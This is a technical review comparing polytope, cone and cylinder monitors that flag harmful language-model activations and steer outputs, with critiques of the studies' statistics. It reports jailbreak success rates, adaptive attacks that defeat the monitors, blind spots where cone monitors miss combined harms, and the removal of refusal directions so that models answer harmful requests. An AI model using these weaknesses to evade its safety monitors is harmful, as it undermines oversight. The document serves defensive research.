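SaP can also change what the model writes, a technique known as steering. While the model generates an answer, SaP checks the activation at layer 20 before the model produces each token. If the activation breaks a facet, SaP looks for a nearby one that satisfies all of them:

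minimise ‖h₀ − h‖₁ subject to φ_k·f(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k

Here h₀ is the original activation, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. Chen and colleagues approximate the solution with 100 steps of gradient descent on a loss that adds the distance to the violations. The remaining layers then process the new activation.

They tested this with nine attack methods, which rewrite or extend harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. For each model, they trained SaP on responses to the three most effective attacks other than the Adaptive Attack, an advanced method they used only for testing. They treated every token of an unsafe response as an unsafe example. For comparison, they also steered with a plain neural network that had the same number of parameters and was trained on the same labels. The success rates below are averages over the nine attacks,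 and all figures are percentages.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 12.9 | 55.8 | 27.6 |
| Attack success, steering with SaP | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11.8 |
| Attack success, steering with the neural network | 5.1 | 40.5 | 16.4 |
| Classification accuracy, SaP | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Classification accuracy, neural network | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |

With SaP, nearly all the attacks that still succeed on Qwen2 are from the Adaptive Attack, which succeeded every time with or without SaP. The other eight attacks had an average success rate of 0.8%. On Ministral, SaP often produced incoherent text under attack. Incoherent answers rarely count as harmful, so they may explain part of the improvement there.

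### What the polytope offers in return

The neural network told safe responses from unsafe ones more accurately than the polytope did on all three models. Chen and colleagues respond that classification accuracy does not predict how well a classifier steers a model, and that good steering depends on an explicit geometric model of the safe set. They also argue that people can inspect the polytope's individual facets.

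Better steering does not help a monitor that only raises alarms, and another SaP test points to a problem with false alarms. This test replaced the next token with "Sorry", instead of steering, whenever the polytope flagged the model's activation. Ministral's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, little better than guessing, so the polytope must have flagged many ordinary exam questions. The other two models lost less than two points. One likely reason for Ministral's false alarms is that the polytope's safe training examples were safe responses to attacks, not everyday traffic. With steering, Ministral still scored 63.3%, so the false alarms could not have been detected from that score alone.

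The steering advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) retested SaP on requests for harmful behaviours that were absent from its training data. SaP reduced attack success from 51.2% to 23.9% on Ministral and from 23.9% to 5.4% on Qwen2, but attack success rose slightly on Llama2, from 6.1% to 6.9%. Under the Adaptive Attack, the success rate with SaP stayed within about four points of the undefended rate on every model, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tests SaP had cut it from 60% to 2% on Llama2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral. Tran and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a harder split of the data, but they also varied SaP's steering strength, and this did not close the gap.

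Their method steers with curved boundaries, computed by small neural networks, and brought the average success rate of the standard attacks below 1.5% on all four models they tested. Good steering evidently does not require a flat-sided safe set. In a separate test on Qwen2-1.5B, they trained one boundary for each of 14 harm categories and merged them. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 2.9% with flat boundaries and to 0.9% with curved ones, so flat boundaries were enough to achieve most of the reduction. SaP's repeated gradient steps also made it slow. It added 191 milliseconds to each token it corrected, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for their method, which uses a formula.

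### What the facets detect

To find out what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope with 50 facets on BeaverTails without using the category labels. They then measured the mutual information between each facet's violations and each category label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Without the concept encoder, individual facets were associated with many categories. Facet 36, for example, scored above 0.93 out of 1 for eight of them. With the encoder, a facet that scored high for one category less often scored high for others.

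This is evidence of some specialisation, but the scale makes the specialisation look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues divided each category's values by that category's largest value, so every category has a facet that scores 1, even if the underlying association is weak.

Within the child abuse category, different facets seem to respond to different topics. Chen and colleagues masked particular words and measured how much each facet's response changed. Facet 7 was most sensitive to words about kidnapping, facet 22 to sexual content and facet 26 to bullying. An operator could use this information to see why a monitor raised an alarm, which they could not tell from a single harmfulness score. The experiment does not establish that a facet covers its topic completely or excludes harmless mentions of it.

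### How many facets are needed

Chen and colleagues varied the number of facets. Attack success on Llama2 fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, while the other two models kept improving up to about 30 facets. They also compared a one-facet version with the full polytope and the neural network on BeaverTails. The table gives percentage accuracy, first for separate classifiers (averaged over the 14 categories) and then for one classifier trained on all the data.

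| | One facet | Polytope | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, separate | 83.1 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-8B, separate | 82.9 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, separate | 82.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Llama2-7B, all data | 81.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Ministral-8B, all data | 80.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, all data | 79.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

Extra facets added five to seven points for separate categories but only one or two on the combined data. If extra facets help by covering different kinds of harm, the larger gain should have been on the combined data, where one classifier has to handle every category.

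Two features of the separate tests inflate the gain. First, in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and category, the polytope's score is the best of seven facet counts, selected after seeing the results on the test data. Second, some one-facet classifiers apparently failed to train. On Ministral, the one-facet classifier for animal abuse scored exactly 50% in all five runs, which is what a classifier gets on balanced data by giving every input the same label. On Qwen2, one facet reached 93.5% for the same category, the best result of any facet count. A single facet was also the best choice for drug abuse and financial crime on both larger models.

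Uehara and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2-1.5B, training a separate polytope for each category from randomly oriented facets. The best number of facets ranged from 5 for child abuse and privacy violations to 25 for discrimination and hate speech. (They write that self-harm and violence did best with two, but their table lists 15 for both.) For discrimination and violence, the added facets mostly duplicated existing ones. Accuracy hardly changed as facets were added, while the number of facets that each unsafe example violated kept growing.

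### Starting from a sparse autoencoder

Uehara and colleagues replaced SaP's encoder with a full sparse autoencoder to avoid a separate search for every category. They first trained the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, then grouped the encoded unsafe examples into clusters and gave each cluster one facet. Each facet initially pointed toward its cluster's centre, with a threshold low enough to flag every member. They then trained the facets and the autoencoder together.

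On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure produced two facets for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies from 94.9% to 99.0%. It produced three for unethical behaviour, and there is no result for sexual content. On the base model, it also produced two facets for 12 categories, but accuracies were as low as 80.6%.

On Qwen2-1.5B, the procedure chose two facets for ten categories. For most of them, accuracy fell below the best result from random starts.

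| Category | Best facet count, random start | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with two facets, SAE start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 5 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| Unethical behaviour | 20 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Hate speech | 25 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Sexual content | 10 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| Animal abuse | 6 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Privacy violation | 5 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Discrimination | 25 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Violence | 15 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
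| Self-harm | 15 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Terrorism | 6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

For child abuse, the share of errors more than doubled, from 6.9% to 16.7%. Using three fewer facets is not worth that increase, since each facet takes so little computation.

Uehara and colleagues call two facets "optimal" because that clustering had the highest silhouette score; they did not choose the number by accuracy. The silhouette score measures how much closer each point lies to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It requires at least two clusters, so the procedure could not have chosen a single facet, even though the stated range starts at one.

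It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributed. In the comparison of layers, two randomly initialized facets averaged 97.2% on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B at layer 32. Facets initialized with the autoencoder averaged 97.0% over the 13 categories with results, nearly all from the same layer. On Qwen2-1.5B, two randomly initialized facets averaged 89.0% at layer 28, higher than the 88.4% average of the best results from the facet sweep. Because that sweep included two facets, its best results could average lower only if the figures came from different runs or settings, so differences of about a point mean little. Two facets appear to be enough on the larger model, with or without the autoencoder.

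### Whether two facets make harm linear

Uehara and colleagues take the small number of facets as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. They limit the claim to the autoencoder's feature space, which makes it much weaker.

The facets are flat in the 16,384 encoded features, but the encoder's ReLU bends them in the original activation space. For example, if an activation has one coordinate h and the encoder produces two features, f₁ = ReLU(h) and f₂ = ReLU(−h), their sum is the absolute value of h. The single facet f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1 therefore marks everything outside the interval from −1 to 1 as unsafe, which would take two half-spaces in the original space. The facet −f₁ − f₂ ≤ −1 marks only the inside of that interval as unsafe. No polytope in the original space could do that, because the unsafe region lies between two safe ones. With thousands of features, a single facet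 can correspond to a very complicated boundary in the original space. This may also be why extra facets added so little in Chen and colleagues' test on the combined data.

Training the encoder together with the facets weakens the inference further. An ordinary neural classifier also ends in a flat boundary, and its earlier layers learn features that such a boundary can separate, but this does not show that the classes were linearly separable in the input. Having to reconstruct activations restricts the autoencoder, but the encoder can still bend the boundary where this helps fit the labels. A fairer test would freeze the autoencoder before fitting the facets, or fit them directly to activations, and would include a single facet as a baseline. A control with shuffled labels would show how much the encoder can separate through capacity alone.

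Chen and colleagues ran SaP without its encoder, but they measured steering, not classification. On Ministral, seven attacks had an average success rate of 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. The average was 48% on the undefended model, so flat facets on raw activations gave no protection. On Qwen2, the facets worked as well without the encoder as with it. Llorente-Saguer's probes are better evidence for a roughly linear boundary, because they detected most harmful prompts with a single direction in the raw activations.

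## Replacing half-spaces with cones

A half-space flags every activation beyond its flat boundary, however far the activation lies to the side. Uehara and colleagues suggest that a tighter region may fit better if the unsafe activations of a harm category concentrate along one direction. They replace each half-space with a cone, which flags an activation only if it lies within a certain angle of the cone's axis.

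### Axis, apex and aperture

Training fits three things for each cone. The axis φ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the cone opens. The apex a is the cone's tip, at distance ξ from the origin along the axis, so a = ξφ. The aperture α is the angle between the axis and the cone's surface. For a point z, which in this method is usually the vector of sparse autoencoder features, the score is

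s = (z − a)·φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α

and the monitor flags z if the score is positive for at least one cone. The term (z − a)·φ measures how far z lies beyond the apex in the direction of the axis. It equals ‖z − a‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle at the apex between the axis and the line to z, so

s = ‖z − a‖ (cos θ − cos α)

This is positive exactly when θ is smaller than α.

At an aperture of 90 degrees, cos α is 0, so the first formula becomes s = z·φ − a·φ. Since φ has length 1, a·φ equals ξ, and the score is the same as a flat facet's, s = φ·z − ξ. Uehara and colleagues cap the aperture at 90 degrees, so a cone always lies inside the half-space with the same axis and apex. Narrowing the aperture can only remove false alarms and add misses, unless training also moves the apex or turns the axis.

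A cone is close to a linear probe. Once the apex is fixed, the score in the first formula is a weighted sum of the coordinates of z and one extra number, the distance from z to the apex. Conic classifiers are older than this use of them. *Low-dimensional Interpretable Kernels with Conic Discriminant Functions for Classification* (2020) similarly notes that separating two classes with one of Gasimov and Ozturk's polyhedral conic functions amounts to separating them with a flat boundary in a space with one more dimension.

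### A cone in two dimensions

Suppose the axis is (1, 0), the apex is (2, 0) and the aperture is 60 degrees, so cos α is 0.5. The half-space with the same axis and apex flags every point whose first coordinate exceeds 2.

| Point | Distance from apex | Angle from axis | Half-space score | Cone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 0° | 2 | 1.00 |
| (4, 1) | 2.24 | 26.6° | 2 | 0.88 |
| (4, 4) | 4.47 | 63.4° | 2 | −0.24 |
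| (3, 4) | 4.12 | 76.0° | 1 | −1.06 |

The half-space and the cone both flag (4, 1), but only the half-space flags (3, 4). That point is in the half-space because it lies 1 unit beyond the apex along the axis. It is outside the cone because its distance from the apex is 4.12, and half of that is more than 1.

Moving a point away from the axis lowers its cone score. A point with a first coordinate of 4 leaves the cone once its second coordinate passes 3.46. Moving a point in the direction of the axis raises both its cone score and its half-space score, and (3, 4) enters the cone when its first coordinate passes 4.31. The cone therefore limits how far the flagged region extends to the side but, like the half-space, extends without limit along the axis.

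Multiplying an activation by a positive constant can also change whether it falls inside the cone. The point (3, 4) is outside, although it is only 53 degrees from the axis as seen from the origin. Tripling it gives (9, 12), which is just inside the cone, at 59.7 degrees from the axis as seen from the apex. An activation's length is irrelevant only when the apex is at the origin.

### Which region is convex

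A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The safe region is convex in Chen and colleagues' polytope, but a cone narrower than 90 degrees makes the unsafe region convex instead. In the example, (4, 4) and (4, −4) are safe but the point halfway between them, (4, 0), is unsafe, which cannot happen when the safe region is a polytope. A cone still cannot isolate a pocket of harmful requests surrounded by safe ones, because it also flags everything farther out in the direction of its axis.

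A polytope monitor flags a union of half-spaces. A cone monitor instead flags a union of cones, which can have gaps between them that widen without limit. Suppose three harm categories have mutually perpendicular axes, and each has a cone with its apex at the origin and an aperture of 50 degrees. An activation with equal positive components along all three axes makes an angle of 54.7 degrees with each, so all three cones miss it, however large it is, while the corresponding half-spaces all flag it. The cone monitor could therefore miss a request that combines several kinds of harm. But the gaps also reduce false alarms on harmless activations that lean slightly toward many harm categories.

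### Cosine thresholds as cones

Many methods compare an activation with a reference direction by their cosine similarity. If the apex is at the origin, the cone's condition s > 0 becomes

(z·φ) / ‖z‖ > cos α

so a threshold on cosine similarity is a cone. A threshold of 0.5, for example, is an aperture of 60 degrees. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives a reason to use angles: activations grow longer from layer to layer in many models, and an angle ignores that growth.

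Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use such a threshold to decide when a model should refuse. Their method adds a "refusal vector" to the model's activations only if the prompt meets a condition. To find a condition vector c for harmful prompts, they average each prompt's activations over its tokens, subtract the overall mean, and take the direction in which the results vary most. They then measure the cosine similarity between a new activation h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. The projection always points to the same side as h, so the similarity works out as

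|c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

which is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The threshold therefore defines a double cone, whose two halves meet at the origin and open along c and −c. The software first passes the projection through tanh, a function that squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, so the real boundary is only approximately conical.

A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the boundary that triggers a refusal. For Zephyr, a similarity above 0.558 triggers a refusal, which corresponds to the inside of a double cone with an aperture of 56 degrees. For Hermes 2 Pro, a similarity below 0.048 triggers one, which corresponds to the outside of a double cone with an aperture of 87 degrees. The search picked the outside for three of the seven models. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares conditional steering with another method and repeats this search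 for its own models, limited to the first 15 layers.

With the condition, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83% of harmful test prompts, up from 19% without steering, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Zephyr's refusal rate rose from 36% to 88% on harmful prompts and from 0.2% to 6.8% on harmless ones. All the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from Alpaca, so the condition may partly detect the difference between datasets. Lee and colleagues also join conditions with "or", for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions. When each condition requires a similarity above its threshold, the combined region is a union of double cones.

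### Apertures near 90 degrees in high dimensions

In two dimensions, a cone with an aperture of 87.1 degrees covers 97% of the directions that a half-space does, but in thousands of dimensions it may cover hardly any of them.

If u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and we rotate the coordinates so that the cone's axis is the first one, then the cosine between u and the axis is u₁. By symmetry, this cosine averages 0, and the squares of the d coordinates, which sum to 1, each average 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) concludes that two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) adds that the probability of any given departure from 90 degrees falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

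With 4,096 coordinates, as in Hermes 2 Pro, the cosine between a random direction and the cone's axis has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cone of 87.1 degrees has its surface at a cosine of 0.051, about 3 standard deviations out, and contains roughly one random direction in 1,700. A cone of 80 degrees has its surface at a cosine of 0.174, about 11 standard deviations out, and contains fewer than one in 10²⁸. A half-space contains half of all random directions. The fraction inside a cone depends heavily on the number of dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text embeddings with 384 coordinates, for which one standard deviation is about 2.9 degrees, so a cone of 87.1 degrees would contain 16% of random directions.

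A cone that excludes most of its half-space can still have an almost flat boundary where the activations are. Suppose every activation lies 100 units from the apex. A cone of 87.1 degrees then flags those that lie more than 5.1 units beyond the apex along the axis, and a half-space shifted 5.1 units outward would flag the same ones. The two differ only if the distances vary. The cone flags an activation 50 units from the apex if it lies more than 2.5 units along the axis, but the threshold for one 200 units away is 10.1. An operator therefore cannot tell from the aperture alone whether a half-space with a different threshold would flag the same activations.

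Unlike random directions, real activations can be closely aligned. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared 169 last-token activations for different demographic groups. At layer 17, their pairwise cosine similarities had a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.73. A cone could contain all of these activations or none, depending on where its axis points.

Uehara and colleagues' cones usually operate on 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, which are never negative, so the angles change again. If every feature were active and its value were the absolute value of a normally distributed number, two random feature vectors would have an average cosine of 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. If a random 1% of the features were active in each vector, the average cosine would be about 0.006, and the vectors would be nearly perpendicular again. To interpret an aperture, we need to know the angles that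 real safe and unsafe activations make with the axis, measured from the apex.

### Why the aperture collapses in training

When Uehara and colleagues fitted the axis, apex and aperture together, the aperture tended to widen until it hit the 90-degree limit, which turned the cone back into a half-space. The score formula helps to explain this. Widening the aperture never lowers a score, because the derivative of s with respect to α is ‖z − a‖ sin α, which is never negative. If the axis starts in a poor direction, unsafe examples lie outside the cone, and widening it brings them in. In thousands of dimensions, a random axis is nearly perpendicular to most directions, so the cone may have to be very wide to contain any unsafe examples. Safe examples that get too close to the cone favor a narrower aperture.

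Uehara and colleagues add that a wide aperture gives training only a weak signal for correcting the axis, so a bad axis and a wide aperture reinforce each other. This claim is doubtful as stated, because at 90 degrees the cone has the same score as a flat facet, and they note elsewhere that training can rotate a flat facet to any orientation. The signal may instead weaken because unsafe examples stop contributing to the loss once a wide cone contains them by a sufficient margin.

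Their remedy is to train in three phases. The first adjusts the axis and apex with the aperture fixed. The second multiplies the aperture by a shrink factor, usually 0.7, and then adjusts only the aperture. The third adjusts everything together. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the three-phase schedule scored at least 93% in every category, while a two-phase schedule scored as low as 53.5% for drug abuse, which is close to guessing.

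This comparison exaggerates the benefit because it sets the worst two-phase run in each category against the best three-phase run. A 90-degree aperture also cannot explain the 53.5% by itself. Flat facets reached 98.7% for drug abuse on the same layer of the same model, so the axis or apex must also have been badly placed. For unethical behaviour on this model, Uehara and colleagues list the polytope at 80.6% and report that the cone beat it by 4.7 percentage points, which would put the cone at about 85% rather than 93%. The numbers may come from different runs.

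They also list five of the best three-phase schedules for the instruction-tuned model. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs in each phase | Starting aperture | After shrinking | Final aperture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 1, 3 | 80° | 56° | 87.1° | 96.7 |
| 10, 1, 10 | 80° | 56° | 88.0° | 96.3 |
| 20, 1, 5 | 60° | 42° | 77.2° | 95.8 |
| 15, 1, 5 | 50° | 35° | 74.9° | 96.1 |
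| 10, 1, 10 | 50° | not given | 74.1° | 96.4 |

In every run the aperture ended wider than it started, even when training first shrank it by 30%. The schedule evidently slows the widening but does not remove its cause. The final aperture also depends on the starting one. Cones that started at 80 degrees ended at 87 or 88, and cones that started at 50 or 60 ended between 74 and 77. Accuracy changed by less than one point.

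The aperture is therefore a poor measure of how widely a category's unsafe activations spread. Uehara and colleagues interpret it as a measure of spread when they report apertures of about 50 degrees for child abuse and self-harm and 70 to 90 degrees for most other categories. Differences between categories could still be informative if every cone had the same starting aperture and schedule.

Joint training does not always collapse. In another experiment, Uehara and colleagues trained 36 cones on all harm categories at once, without separate phases. Nine ended at 90 degrees, but 25 stayed below 78. In the three-phase version of that experiment, 11 apertures stayed at exactly their initial 80 degrees. Uehara and colleagues suspect that the aperture phase was too short. But any aperture that affected the loss should have moved at least slightly, so those 11 cones may have gone unused, like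 many of the facets in SaP.

### Two other meanings of "cone"

Papers on refusal use "cone" for a set of directions that change a model's behaviour, not for a region that contains harmful inputs. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions with two effects. Adding the direction to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. They trained sets of N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

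λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive

has the same effects. For N = 2 the combinations fill a quarter of a plane, and for N = 3 they fill a region like the corner of a room. The sides are flat, unlike the round surface of Uehara and colleagues' cones.

To test each cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time from the model's activations. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the effect weakened faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models than in the larger ones.

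A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions could not serve as the region a monitor flags. Activations in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 have 5,120 coordinates, and the cone has no thickness in the other 5,115 dimensions, so almost no activation would lie inside it. Finding several refusal directions also does not show that harmful requests cluster around an axis.

"Narrow cone" can also describe where all of a model's activations lie, safe and unsafe alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported that the average cosine similarity between the activations of random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If the activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0.

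Later work attributes much of this to a common offset. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that token embeddings, the vectors a model stores for its vocabulary, are spread almost evenly around a centre that lies away from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each token type in GPT-2. In the early and middle layers, these averages were typically about 0.8 times as far from their common centre as that centre was from the origin. In the last layer, the ratio was 0.3.

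The offset can affect monitors that start from clusters. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that grouping activations without first subtracting their mean gives cluster centres that all point in nearly the same direction. Uehara and colleagues' axes may also start out pointing in similar directions, because they come from cluster centres of features that are never negative.

The offset may also explain why Lee and colleagues needed such different thresholds and sometimes had to flag the outside of the cone. They subtracted the mean when finding the condition vector but not when applying it. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and their mean has a component of −5 along c. If harmless prompts average −8 and harmful ones −2, the similarities are 0.08 and 0.02, so harmful prompts fall below the threshold. If the mean were +5, harmless prompts would average 2 and harmful ones 8, so harmful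 prompts would fall above the threshold. Subtracting the mean in either case would leave components of −3 and +3, which the double cone could not separate because their absolute values are equal.

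## Whether cones classify better than half-spaces

The direct evidence comes from one study, in which Uehara and colleagues trained cones and flat facets on the same BeaverTails data, using activations from layer 32 of Qwen3.5-9B. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated it or published another comparison of the two shapes as safety monitors. The nearest experiment is by Tran and colleagues, who steered with both flat and curved boundaries. They tested no cones, and they measured what a steered model wrote, not how accurately a boundary classifies activations. They also compared five-layer neural networks with linear probes, so the number of parameters changed along with the shape.

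### Separate classifiers for each category

Uehara and colleagues first trained a separate classifier for each harm category. They initialised both shapes in two ways. The SAE start points each facet or cone at the centre of a cluster of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The cluster start uses no autoencoder. It reduces the unsafe activations to the 50 directions in which they vary most, clusters them in that smaller space, and uses the centres of those clusters. The cones followed the three-phase schedule.

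The table gives accuracies in per cent for the instruction-tuned model. Each difference is the rounded cone accuracy minus the rounded polytope accuracy, in percentage points.

| Category | Polytope, SAE start | Cone, SAE start | Difference | Polytope, cluster start | Cone, cluster start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal abuse | – | 98.2 | – | 95.5 | 98.2 | +2.7 |
| Child abuse | 95.7 | 97.4 | +1.7 | 92.2 | 94.5 | +2.3 |
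| Controversial topics | 96.0 | 96.2 | +0.2 | 96.1 | 95.9 | −0.2 |
| Discrimination | 96.2 | 96.7 | +0.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 | −0.9 |
| Drug abuse | 99.0 | 98.6 | −0.4 | 98.4 | 98.2 | −0.2 |
| Financial crime | 98.0 | 97.7 | −0.3 | 97.5 | 97.7 | +0.2 |
| Hate speech | 96.7 | 97.0 | +0.3 | 96.7 | 96.0 | −0.7 |
| Misinformation | 95.0 | 94.6 | −0.4 | 93.8 | 93.5 | −0.3 |
| Unethical behaviour | 96.3 | 96.1 | −0.2 | 95.9 | 95.0 | −0.9 |
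| Privacy violation | 98.4 | 98.5 | +0.1 | 98.4 | 97.3 | −1.1 |
| Self-harm | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 95.7 | −0.8 |
| Terrorism | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 94.1 | −2.3 |
| Violence | 97.2 | 97.0 | −0.2 | 95.9 | 95.7 | −0.2 |

With SAE starts, the cone was more accurate than the polytope in five categories, less accurate in five, and tied in two. The cone led by 0.1 points on average, but without the child abuse category the polytope led by 0.04 points. With cluster starts, the polytope was more accurate in 10 of 13 categories and led by 0.2 points on average. Uehara and colleagues write that the cone matches or exceeds the polytope in most categories. With SAE starts, that is true in seven of twelve categories, but the polytope also matches or exceeds the cone in seven.

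Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of 2,000 test examples, the comparison depends on only 40 examples. If each of those were equally likely to favour either classifier, a typical difference in accuracy would be 0.3 points. Most of the differences with SAE starts are no larger than that. The study gives one accuracy for each combination, with no spread over repeated runs, whereas Chen and colleagues ran their BeaverTails classifiers five times.

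Uehara and colleagues compared the best configuration in each category, which gave the cone more chances to score well because its training schedule can vary. Its 13 results with SAE starts average 97.1%, while the best single schedule averaged 96.7%. If both averages cover the same categories, choosing a schedule for each category raised the cone's average by 0.4 points, four times its lead. The polytopes with two randomly oriented facets did about as well without a schedule or an SAE start.

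### How much the starting axes matter

Uehara and colleagues claim that SAE starts "selectively" benefit the cone. They count an improvement over cluster starts in 12 of 13 categories for the cone (p < 0.001) and in 8 of 12 for the polytope (p = 0.11). These p-values come from a sign test and give the probability of at least that many improvements if each category were a coin toss.

The counts do not quite match the other figures. In the rounded accuracies, the cone has 11 improvements and two ties, and the polytope has seven improvements, two declines and three ties. Rounding could make a small difference look like a tie, but the p-values and confidence intervals in the text fit 12 improvements out of 12 for the cone and 8 out of 11 for the polytope. The cone's improvement is convincing on any of these counts, since 11 out of 11 would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

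There is only weak evidence that the SAE start helps the cone more than the polytope. One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference between the two shapes, so their gains have to be compared directly. Over the 12 categories with complete results, the SAE start added 1.2 points to the cone and 0.7 to the polytope. The cone gained more in seven categories, the polytope gained more in four, and one was a tie. A sign test on those counts gives p = 0.27, and a paired t-test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, gives about 0.06.

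Even if SAE starts do help the cone more than the polytope, that would not show that the cone captures the unsafe region more accurately. In the same 12 categories, the cone was 0.4 points behind the polytope with cluster starts and 0.1 points ahead with SAE starts, so the better start mostly removed the cone's disadvantage. This fits the geometry, because a badly placed axis harms a narrow cone more than it harms a half-space.

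The two starts also differ in the number of facets they produce. On this model, the SAE start produced two or three per category, while the cluster start produced 29 for child abuse and 30 each for self-harm and terrorism. The cone gained most from the SAE start in those three categories, by 2.9, 1.8 and 2.3 points respectively. If the cones used the same counts as the polytopes, part of that gain may come from fitting two or three cones instead of about 30, rather than from better axes.

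### One classifier for all categories

The cone did better when Uehara and colleagues trained a single classifier on all 14 categories. They used 268,370 training examples and 29,414 test examples, half of them safe, and gave each shape 36 constraints. They describe 36 as the sum of the counts that the SAE start selected, but that matches their counts for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, not for the model in this test. They also tested the classifier on each category separately, and the last two columns average those results. All figures are percentages.

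| Shape | Accuracy, all test data | False positive rate, category average | False negative rate, category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 94.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Cylinder | 95.0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Cone, three-phase training | 95.3 | – | – |
| Cone, single-phase training | 95.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

With nearly 30,000 test examples, sampling error in each accuracy is only about 0.13 points, too small to explain the cone's lead of 1.6 points. The choice of threshold alone doesn't explain it either, because the single-phase cone missed about as many unsafe inputs as the polytope and raised half as many false alarms. The cone was ahead in all 14 categories, by 0.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gap was on controversial topics, where the two shapes had performed almost equally well as separate classifiers.

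Uehara and colleagues give a reason for the gap that is unrelated to roundness. They rescale each axis of their cones and cylinders to length 1, but they do not rescale the polytope's normals, the vectors that orient its facets. After training, the normals ranged in length from 4.9 to 17.3.

The length of a facet's normal does not affect the final decision by itself, because multiplying φ and ξ by the same positive number leaves the boundary φ·z = ξ where it was. But this also multiplies every score for that facet, and training uses the scores. Suppose an unsafe activation lies 2 units beyond a facet whose normal has length 4.9, and 1 unit beyond another whose normal has length 17.3. Its scores are 9.8 and 17.3, so a method that assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most would pick the second facet, whose boundary is nearer, only because its normal is longer. The length also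 changes the margin, since a required score of 5 means a distance of about 1 unit from the first facet and 0.3 from the second.

This problem should grow with the number of facets competing for examples, and the results fit that pattern. In the 12 categories that both tests cover, using one shared classifier instead of separate ones lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points for the polytope and 1.7 points for the cone. SaP's penalty on large weights limits the lengths of the normals but does not make them equal.

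The cylinder gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from this. A cylinder constraint flags an activation if it lies within a radius r of the axis or if its position along the axis falls outside the range from 0 to ξ. When r is zero, only the second condition applies, and the safe region is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. In the shared classifier, 27 of the 36 radii shrank to exactly zero and only one kept a meaningful value. The cylinder classifier was therefore almost entirely flat-sided, but with normals of length 1. It reached 95.0%, which is 1.0 point above the polytope and 0.6 below the better cone. It was also the most accurate of the four classifiers on animal abuse, misinformation and sexual content.

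The cylinder is not a clean control, because a slab has two flat sides and a facet has one. Still, most of the cone's lead over the polytope evidently doesn't require a cone. The remaining 0.6 points are hard to attribute to shape, because the training schedule alone changed the cone's accuracy by 0.3 points. Unexpectedly, the three-phase schedule, which was designed to improve the cone's results, did slightly worse here than training everything at once.

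Uehara and colleagues see the collapsed radii as confirming an earlier negative result, in which the cylinder did not beat the best polytope in any category on Qwen2-1.5B. The radius was indeed useless in the shared classifier, but there the cylinder beat the polytope. The earlier test also used activations from layer 26 for the cylinder and layer 28 for the polytope, and the cylinder's 60.6% for violence, against 88.4% for the polytope, looks like the result of a failed training run. Because the ranking reversed between the two experiments, it probably depends on how the shapes were trained.

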